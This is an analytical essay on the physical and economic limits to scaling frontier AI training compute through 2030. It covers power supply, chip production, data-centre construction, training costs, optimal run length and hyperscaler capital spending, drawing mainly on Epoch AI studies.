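In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to runs of about 2e29 FLOP. For each possible bottleneck, it estimated the supply in 2030, the share that one developer could get and the largest run that share would allow.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2e29 FLOP by scaling up from the largest Llama 3 model, whose roughly 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts including cooling. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3's, or 6 gigawatts.

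For the supply, Epoch AI expected US data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for training, it could put about 8 gigawatts into one run spread over many sites. The study gave wide ranges around its central estimates:

| Possible bottleneck | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run in FLOP |
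|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across a US network | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would become the limit before chips did.

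So far, construction has matched or exceeded this forecast. Colossus 2 could already do 1e28 FLOP, the bottom of the range for one campus in 2030, in just over three months of 8-bit training. AI data centres in North America had about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and the study's central projection implied growth of 47% a year, to about 9.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The 99 sites that Epoch AI now tracks, most of them in the United States, already have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites it then tracked had 44% of the world's AI computing capacity.

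Growth in chip production is also near the top of the expected range. The study projected that the number of AI chips made would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Epoch AI now finds that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If chips get 1.4 times faster each year, the number sold is growing by about 80% a year.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents. If that total keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, it will reach about 790 million by the end of 2029. A developer that had a fifth of them and used 80% of its share for training would have about 126 million for training, more than the 100 million in the study's central estimate. If sales only doubled each year, the developer would have about 60 million, still well within the study's range.

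It is harder to tell whether the training runs themselves are on track. Fourfold growth a year from Llama 3's 4e25 FLOP would give about 1e27 by late 2026, which is close to unconfirmed guesses for recent models. Reaching 2e29 in 2030 would then take another four years of growth at nearly the same rate.

### How much power the largest runs may need

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint report by Epoch AI and a research institute for the electricity industry, forecasts the power demand of individual runs. It uses the relation

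growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

Starting in 2018, training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. If efficiency improves by 40% a year and runs get 15% longer each year, sustaining that growth requires power to grow by a factor of 4.2 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.6, a year. The largest runs used 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025 and are forecast to use 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

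The power a training run needs depends heavily on how long it lasts. Runs used to get 25% to 50% longer each year, which spread the same energy over more time. The forecast assumes that this growth slows to between 10% and 20% a year, because many runs already last over 100 days and developers don't want to fall behind while they wait. Developers would then need more power at once to keep compute growing at the same rate. If they accepted slower growth instead, the forecast would be too high.

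Colossus 2 already has enough power for the run forecast for 2028, if its owner devoted the whole site to that run. But no site on Epoch AI's list of the largest planned data centres could supply 4 gigawatts. Fairwater Wisconsin would need about 3 gigawatts, including cooling. For a run of 4 gigawatts or more, a developer would have to build a larger site or link several. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

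The forecast covers only demand for power and does not model in detail whether that demand could be met. Its starting estimate of US AI capacity may also be too low. It put that capacity at 5 gigawatts in August 2025 and assumed this was half the world's total. A few months later, Epoch AI estimated the world total at about 30 gigawatts, which would put US capacity at about 15 gigawatts if the US had half. Starting from 30 gigawatts, reaching the report's figure of more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030 would require growth of only about 35% a year.

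### Getting electricity to a site

Most equipment for supplying electricity takes longer to get than a data centre takes to build. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) collects recent waiting times in the United States. The figure for transmission lines comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study.

| What a developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
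| Permission to connect to the grid | More than 5 years in some regions |
| Gas turbines | 4 to 7 years |
| Transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers | Often several years |
| A new transmission line | About 10 years |
| Solar panels and batteries, off the grid | About 2 years |

The waits are long partly because US electricity use hardly grew for almost two decades, so grid operators and manufacturers had little reason to prepare for rapid growth. In 2024 Epoch AI still put the wait for transformers at two years at most and described gas plants as quick to build. A gas plant may still take less than two years to build, but its developer now has to wait for the turbines.

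AI training is also difficult for a power grid to handle. Thousands of chips across many servers start and stop calculating at the same time, so each server's power demand can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds, in step with the rest.

Some companies therefore generate their own power. For example, xAI used gas generators at the first Colossus site while it waited for more electricity from the grid. Newkirk and colleagues modelled three ways to power a data centre off the grid and compared them with a grid connection at locations across the continental United States. They added the value of the computation lost during construction to the cost of the energy. Solar panels and batteries were rarely the cheapest source of electricity, but they were the best choice in 85% of locations when lost computation was included, or 55% if gas equipment became available sooner. These results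 are for a design that supplies direct current, which solar panels produce and chips use. Avoiding the conversion to alternating current and back cut the lifetime cost of energy by 18%.

By a rough calculation, paying twice as much for electricity is far cheaper than opening a data center a year late. An H100 and its share of the facility need up to about 1.3 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity costs about $1,150, while renting out the chip at $2 an hour brings in about $17,500. The comparison is with income rather than profit, and a company that can use its chips elsewhere in the meantime loses less.

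Power plants are also cheap compared with chips. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100s that one kilowatt can power cost about $17,000. In a December 2025 newsletter, it argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, although in the 2024 study it had expected power to become the limit first.

Forecasts of electricity use have also risen. The 2024 study cited a projection that US data centres would use 400 terawatt-hours a year in 2030, which is near the low end of EPRI's current range of 380 to 790. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) estimates that data centres could use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% now. Under current policies, natural gas would provide most of the new supply.

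Permits and local opposition could still hold this back. Newkirk and colleagues cite a Virginia report which found that new data-centre infrastructure could add $37 a month to a typical household's electricity costs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, says that limits on grid capacity, permits and political support are tightening. The United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, but Gulf states are offering developers energy and capital. A developer that can't build in one country may therefore build in another, though few countries have anything comparable to the US clusters yet. Carnegie finds that Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Epoch AI puts a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2.

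### Making enough chips

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. A process called advanced packaging joins them on a shared base. In 2024, Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to limit chip production more than the supply of processors would.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's processors, could package about 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) a month at the end of 2023. It planned to more than double this within a year and then add 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they would produce until 2026. They increased production quickly at first by converting factories that made ordinary memory, but they can't do this forever. Analysts and manufacturers expected production to grow 45% to 60% a year after that.

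Processor factories expand much more slowly, because each takes years to build and equip. TSMC's total capacity grew by about 8% a year between 2014 and 2023. The two million H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of the company's capacity for that generation of chips, so AI chip production can keep growing for several years by taking capacity from phones and other products. Epoch AI estimated that if TSMC used all its advanced factories for AI until 2030, the largest training run could reach 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP.

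Production has grown very fast since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, with the computing capacity of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That capacity equals the highest forecast for NVIDIA's H100 shipments in all of 2024 and is twice what Broadcom shipped in the previous quarter.

Training compute grows about fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grows only about 2.5-fold, so this pace can't last. Unless runs keep getting longer, the largest run's share of the stock has to double every year. A run with 200,000 H100-equivalents would have used 1% of the stock at the end of 2025. After six years of doubling, the largest run would need 64%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the leading developers can still gain by taking a larger share of existing capacity. After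 that, their growth will depend on total chip production.

### Delays and ceilings

Manufacturers know how to make more packaging lines, memory, turbines and electrical transformers. A shortage raises prices, companies expand, and supply catches up a few years later. For a developer with a deadline, though, that delay can be as limiting as a fixed cap on supply. If training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, a two-year delay leaves a run with 1/25 of the compute it would have had on trend.

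Larger projects may also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years as the typical time to build a very large data centre, although xAI built the first Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. If each tenfold increase in scale adds a year or more, growth will slow even when money is plentiful. So far, the effect looks smaller than the essay suggested. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion in 2028, rather than in late 2029 or 2030 as the essay projected.

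Epoch AI doubted that a single local network would provide more than 10 gigawatts for training by 2030, since that would roughly equal the power supplied to all the data centres in Northern Virginia. The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023. Supplying more than about 100 gigawatts of new power for AI would take unprecedented effort, because the country would also need more gas wells, pipelines and transmission lines. Money can't guarantee permits for these projects, although a government can change its rules much faster than anyone can build a transmission line.

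### Data centres in orbit

A satellite doesn't need a grid connection, and in a suitable orbit its solar panels are almost always in sunlight. In November 2025 Starcloud, a start-up, launched a satellite with an H100, which it later used to train a very small language model. Google announced Project Suncatcher that same November, with plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027. Google had already exposed one of its chips to a proton beam, and the chip's memory began to show errors only after almost three times the radiation expected over five years in orbit. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

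These tests are tiny compared with data centres on the ground, and a larger one would have to shed far more heat. Without air or water to carry heat away, a satellite must radiate it into space. An ideal surface at temperature T, in kelvin, gives off

watts per square metre = 5.67e-8 × T⁴

At 300 kelvin, each square metre of panel radiates about 460 watts from one side, or 920 from both. A satellite would need about 1.4 square kilometres of panels to shed the heat from Colossus 2's computing hardware, and more in practice because the panels would also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. At 350 kelvin the area falls by almost half, but the chips have to run hotter.

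The solar panels would be larger than the radiators, at about 3 square kilometres if they convert 30% of the sunlight. Heat therefore doesn't rule out a gigawatt in orbit, but removing it adds a lot of mass. If the radiators weighed 5 kilograms per square metre, they alone would weigh about 6,800 tonnes, roughly 16 times as much as the International Space Station. Launch costs would have to fall a long way. Moving to orbit also wouldn't relieve a shortage of chips.

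### The energy of the Earth and the Sun

Forethought estimated how far chip production could grow before energy limited it, setting aside cost and politics. It started from an estimate that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and assumed that this share could grow 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000 times. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Collecting all the Sun's output in space would multiply this by another billion, or 9 more orders of magnitude.

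Existing AI data centres, with 30 gigawatts of capacity, would use about 0.5% to 0.7% of the world's electricity if they ran at 60% to 80% of capacity on average. That share would have to grow by a factor of roughly 15 to 60 to reach 10% to 30%.

The factor of 3,000 is also extreme. The world's energy use in 2021 averaged 1.6e13 watts. Multiplying by 3,000 gives 4.8e16 watts, or 28% of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Ordinary solar panels convert only 20% to 25% of the light that falls on them, so covering every continent and ocean with them would not supply that much power.

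Exponential growth would use up even these amounts quickly. The record power for a single site has doubled every ten months. If AI's total power grew at that rate, it would increase 300,000-fold in about 15 years and another billion-fold in the 25 years after that.

No single training run could make good use of so much energy. Light takes almost 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so computers spread around the Sun at that distance could combine their results fewer than 8,000 times in 90 days.

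## How large a training run is worth paying for?

Cost keeps training runs far smaller than physics allows. The largest known run cost about half a billion dollars and used computers worth several billion. Whether a larger run is worth paying for depends on how much a better model would earn, which nobody can calculate in advance. The most economical length for a run is clearer, and at present it is probably less than a year.

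### What a run costs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated costs for frontier models released up to the end of 2023. They counted the value that the hardware lost during the final run, plus the electricity. On average, the cost divided as follows:

| Part of the cost | Share |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% |
| The rest of the servers, including the seller's markup | 29% |
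| The network between servers | 17% |
| Electricity | 9% |

For four models, they also estimated the cost of experiments and staff. With those costs added, pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total, and energy made up only 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough because they depend on guesses about how much time each listed contributor spent on the model. The estimates leave out the cost of buildings and of buying training data.

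The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs calculated from rental prices were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate. Epoch AI's current figure for growth is a factor of 3.5 a year.

Cottier and his colleagues, starting from $40 million for GPT-4, expected the first billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million in mid-2025, which was somewhat ahead of that path. In Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, which Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*, the record is still in the hundreds of millions. But few developers of closed models disclose enough to estimate their costs. Informal guesses put some 2026 models at 1e27 FLOP, which would cost about $1 billion at Grok 4's rate of about 1e18 FLOP per dollar.

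### Why the cluster costs more than the run

The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the estimated cost of the run. The chips were still useful afterwards, so Cottier and his colleagues counted only the value the chips lost during the run as its hardware cost. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips appear. At that rate, a 90-day run on a new $1 billion cluster would cost about $80 million, plus electricity.

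Someone still has to raise the full billion at the start and bear the risk that the chips lose value faster than expected. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spreading the upfront cost over five years, without interest, brings the total to $8.5 billion a year, so a 90-day run on the whole site would cost about $2.1 billion. If the owner can't find good uses for the site during the rest of the five years, each run costs much more.

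The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of only 1.9 a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The paper attributes the gap between this and the 2.4 figure partly to longer runs, which use the same machine for more of its life, and partly to rising staff costs. Longer runs are the better explanation, because the 2.4 figure doesn't include staff costs.

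### When to stop spending

In principle, a developer should keep enlarging a run until the next dollar of compute adds no more than a dollar of value. Suppose a FLOP costs p dollars, the reducible loss is k × C^(-a) for a run of C FLOP, and lowering the loss by one unit is worth v dollars. The next FLOP is then worth a × v × k × C^(-a-1) dollars. Setting this equal to p gives the best size:

C = (a × v × k / p)^(1/(1+a))

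When a is about 1/6, C grows as (v/p)^(6/7), so if a lower loss is worth ten times as much as the developer thought, the best run is about seven times larger. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on v, which nobody knows.

The table shows what v would have to be. It extends the corrected Chinchilla fit to recent budgets, which are far larger than those in the experiments used for the fit, and assumes 1e18 FLOP per dollar.

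| Increase in training compute | Extra cost | Fall in loss | Cost per 0.001 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e26 to 1e27 FLOP | $0.5 billion | 0.0055 | $90 million |
| 1e27 to 2e27 FLOP | $1 billion | 0.0048 | $210 million |
| 2e27 to 4e27 FLOP | $2 billion | 0.0043 | $470 million |

A developer should pay for the first doubling if lowering the loss by 0.001 is worth more than $90 million to it, and for the third only if it is worth more than $470 million. No market sets a price for lower loss, because customers pay for working software or correct answers. A small fall in loss might make a model reliable enough for a new kind of work, or customers might not notice it.

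The value of a training run also depends on competitors' models. A model that is the best available for six months can earn far more than the same model released just after a better one. And the largest run doesn't always produce the best model. The publication Transformer reports that reviewers did not consider xAI's Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result, and that spending money is costly but easier than improving algorithms.

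### How long a run should last

A developer who needs a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait for better chips and methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out the best compromise for a developer with a fixed budget who buys the hardware when the run starts.

Suppose the effective compute per dollar grows at a continuous rate g. A run of length T that ends on a fixed date starts T years before it, when hardware and methods were worse by a factor of e^(-gT). The run therefore yields effective compute in proportion to

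T × e^(-gT)

The derivative is (1 - gT) × e^(-gT), which is zero when T = 1/g. If efficiency improves by a factor F each year, then g = ln F. When several things improve together, their rates add.

| What improves while the developer waits | g | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar, 1.49 times a year | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
| Chips, and training methods 3 times a year | 1.50 | 8 months |
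| Chips, and training methods 6 times a year | 2.19 | 5.5 months |
| Chips, methods 3 times a year, and the budget 3.5 times a year | 2.75 | 4.4 months |

The last row assumes that the developer can't add chips once the run has started. If the developer can add chips as money comes in, it has no reason to delay the start to get a bigger budget. Epoch AI thinks adding chips mid-run is feasible with some engineering effort, so it leaves budgets out of its calculation. Assuming that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and methods by a factor of 3, it gets a limit of 8.6 months, usually rounded to nine, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

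Shortening a training run reduces effective compute by less than one might expect. With g at 1.50, a four-month run yields 82% as much effective compute as an eight-month run on the same budget, and a 90-day run yields 69%. A developer under pressure from competitors could reasonably accept that loss.

The formula also includes the full price of the hardware in the cost of the run, as if the chips were worthless afterwards. A developer who has other work for the chips can buy more of them and finish the run sooner. Renting strengthens the incentive to shorten runs, since a customer who needs only a small part of a cloud company's capacity can wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent a very large number of chips. Nine months is therefore better read as an upper limit on the length of a run than as a target.

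Frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers will need faster growth in the number or speed of their chips to keep training compute growing at its present rate.

### Final runs, experiments and users

The same stopping rule applies to every use of a chip. A dollar spent on a larger run could instead pay for experiments or for serving customers, and a developer does best when the last dollar spent on each brings the same return.

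In practice, final training runs get a small share of what AI companies spend on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

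These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. The Chinese companies' totals come from their stock-market listing documents, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, and falls to about 12% if all its video models are excluded.

Experiments can be worth this much because a better method improves every later run. If a developer with $1 billion spends half of it on experiments and finds a method three times as efficient, the remaining $500 million buys 1.5 times as much effective compute as the full $1 billion would have without it. A company behind the frontier can copy some of these discoveries, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to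 test it.

Epoch AI has also compared the cost of research and development compute with that of serving users:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for users | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $53 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $27 million |

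Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year, so they are less reliable than the other two companies' figures. All three spent more on compute than they earned.

Competition between these uses probably explains why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Pretraining at 1e27 FLOP, which would have continued the trend of earlier GPT models, would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. That would have occupied around half of the company's chips for three months. One estimate put the share needed to serve users at 44%, which would have left almost nothing for experiments.

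OpenAI could also improve its models more cheaply through reinforcement learning, which at that early stage still brought large gains for little compute. By the stopping rule, OpenAI did better to spend its next dollar there. This advantage shrinks as developers scale up reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's choice for GPT-5 doesn't imply that later models will also use less compute.

### Capital spending and revenue

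The computers used for these runs mostly belong to a few very large companies, often called hyperscalers. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, expected the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $690 billion in their 2026 financial years. The Next Web (2026), using figures compiled by Reuters, reports that the consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total for all companies will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

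This spending is growing much faster than the companies' revenue. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) calculates that in 2025 the revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew by an average of 16.5% and their capital spending by 60%. Their plans for 2026 implied growth of 15.5% in revenue and 80% in capital spending.

Epoch AI used the five hyperscalers' filings with US regulators to compare their spending with their operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by 23%, which would make them equal around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026), a website for investment advisers, reports that spending had already passed cash flow in the second quarter. The filings are reliable, but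 their spending figures cover all property and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses, so they overstate spending on AI.

The companies remain profitable and can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity, and Amazon sold bonds. But they have less room to increase spending than before. Amazon's cash flow after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30%.

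The revenue of the leading AI developers is much smaller than this investment, but it is growing faster. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026. OpenAI's was above $25 billion in February. Annualised revenue extends a short period's sales to a full year, so it is less certain than revenue earned over twelve months.

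These two figures add up to $72 billion. If $1 trillion of equipment lasts five years, it has to bring in $200 billion a year to recover its cost, before electricity, staff and interest. This comparison understates what the equipment earns, because the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Much of the rest runs other products, such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media, and the $72 billion doesn't include their revenue.

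### Can the money keep growing?

The best evidence that the spending may pay off comes from Anthropic. In 2025 its compute cost about 1.5 times its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, which is less than its annualised revenue in May. Customers also seem to want more computing than they can get. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% during the year.

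Lenders have financed computing capacity well before the revenue arrived. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for Google's TPU chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accept 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt backed by Broadcom but require 8.5% on the part that isn't. The unbacked debt is also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise doesn't explain the whole difference in rates.

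Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. But a supplier's promise shifts risk without removing it. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might miss its payments just as the chips lost their resale value and Broadcom's own sales declined. The Information reports the opposite view, that capital is already the main bottleneck, in an article about a panel of executives from three cloud companies. All three companies need to raise a lot of capital, so they have a stake in the answer.

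Developers also have to commit to capacity before they know how much they will need. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that some competitors were taking too much risk. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares. By May, however, Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity at xAI's data centres, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argues that Anthropic had underestimated demand, which suggests that buying too little capacity can also be expensive.

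The case for a slowdown is strongest for the end of the decade. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates what a leading training system costs, including everything around the chips:

| Year | Cost of the system |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $4 billion to $5 billion |
| 2026 | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

According to the essay, $140 billion is barely plausible, and $770 billion is out of reach unless AI has become far more valuable by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.55. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase that the essay projects for 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years.

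Readers of the essay pointed out that chipmakers' profit margins would probably shrink if demand levelled off. The essayist replied that this could cut the cost of a system by at most about 60%, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another estimate in the discussion, growth of 1.56 times a year, shortens the period to about 17 years, but the slowdown would still be severe.

Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the whole economy. In its scenario, the leading developers can no longer gain by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and purchases of computing capacity have to grow fourfold a year. If the capacity each dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of today's world output.

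Only a very large economic effect could justify that. In an essay on algorithmic progress, Epoch AI points out that about 60% of US national income goes to workers and about 0.6% to computing hardware. If AI could replace most human labour, compute spending might therefore grow a hundredfold. If AI remains a tool that people work with, no comparable pool of money exists to pay for continued growth at this rate.

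### The slowdown forecast in 2022

An earlier prediction of this kind was premature. In 2022 CSET argued that the growth of training compute could not continue for long, and that a slowdown might already have begun, because training was expensive, the supply of AI chips was limited, and traffic between many processors was difficult to manage. CSET thought it almost certain that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to maintain the previous decade's rate of growth.

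CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model from 2012, which works out to growth of about 5.3 times a year. Frontier training compute has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, so by this measure growth has hardly slowed. CSET's report also cited a 2018 OpenAI analysis that found compute doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year, and growth has since fallen well below that rate.

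The obstacles were real, and chips are still scarce. But CSET underestimated how much companies would pay to overcome them, especially after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and showed that people would use language models on a large scale. Its argument that rising costs must eventually end the trend is still sound. But it is hard to predict when the trend will end, because how much companies can afford to spend depends on how useful the next models turn out to be. Forecasts for 2028 face the same difficulty.

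### Why cheaper training has raised spending

So far, developers have spent more on training when it needed less compute, although they could have spent less. Axios describes this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that their total spending or consumption rises. If the price of a computation halves, spending rises by 50% if customers buy three times as much, but falls by 25% if they buy only 1.5 times as much.

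Epoch AI's essay warns against relying on the Jevons paradox as an explanation, because most studies of energy markets, where the idea comes from, find that efficiency reduces total consumption. The essay proposes two more specific reasons why AI has been different. A better method raises the performance a developer can expect from a very large run, which makes such a run more attractive. Cheaper and better models can also do work that people or other products did before, so customers shift spending to AI.

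The first reason doesn't explain rising spending by itself. In the formula for the best size of a run, halving the cost of effective compute makes the best run 1.8 times larger but lowers the developer's spending by 9%. Spending rises only if the value of a lower loss also rises, for example because the better model opens a new market, so the second reason explains most of the increase.

Methods improved and spending grew in the same years, so better methods don't always lead to lower spending. This doesn't prove that better methods caused the increase, because investors might have spent as much or more without them.

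The effect can reverse, as it did in general computing. The price of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. US spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell as a share even though computers kept getting cheaper. One explanation is that most people who wanted a computer had one. If AI reaches that point, a method that halves the cost of training or running a model will mostly reduce total spending.
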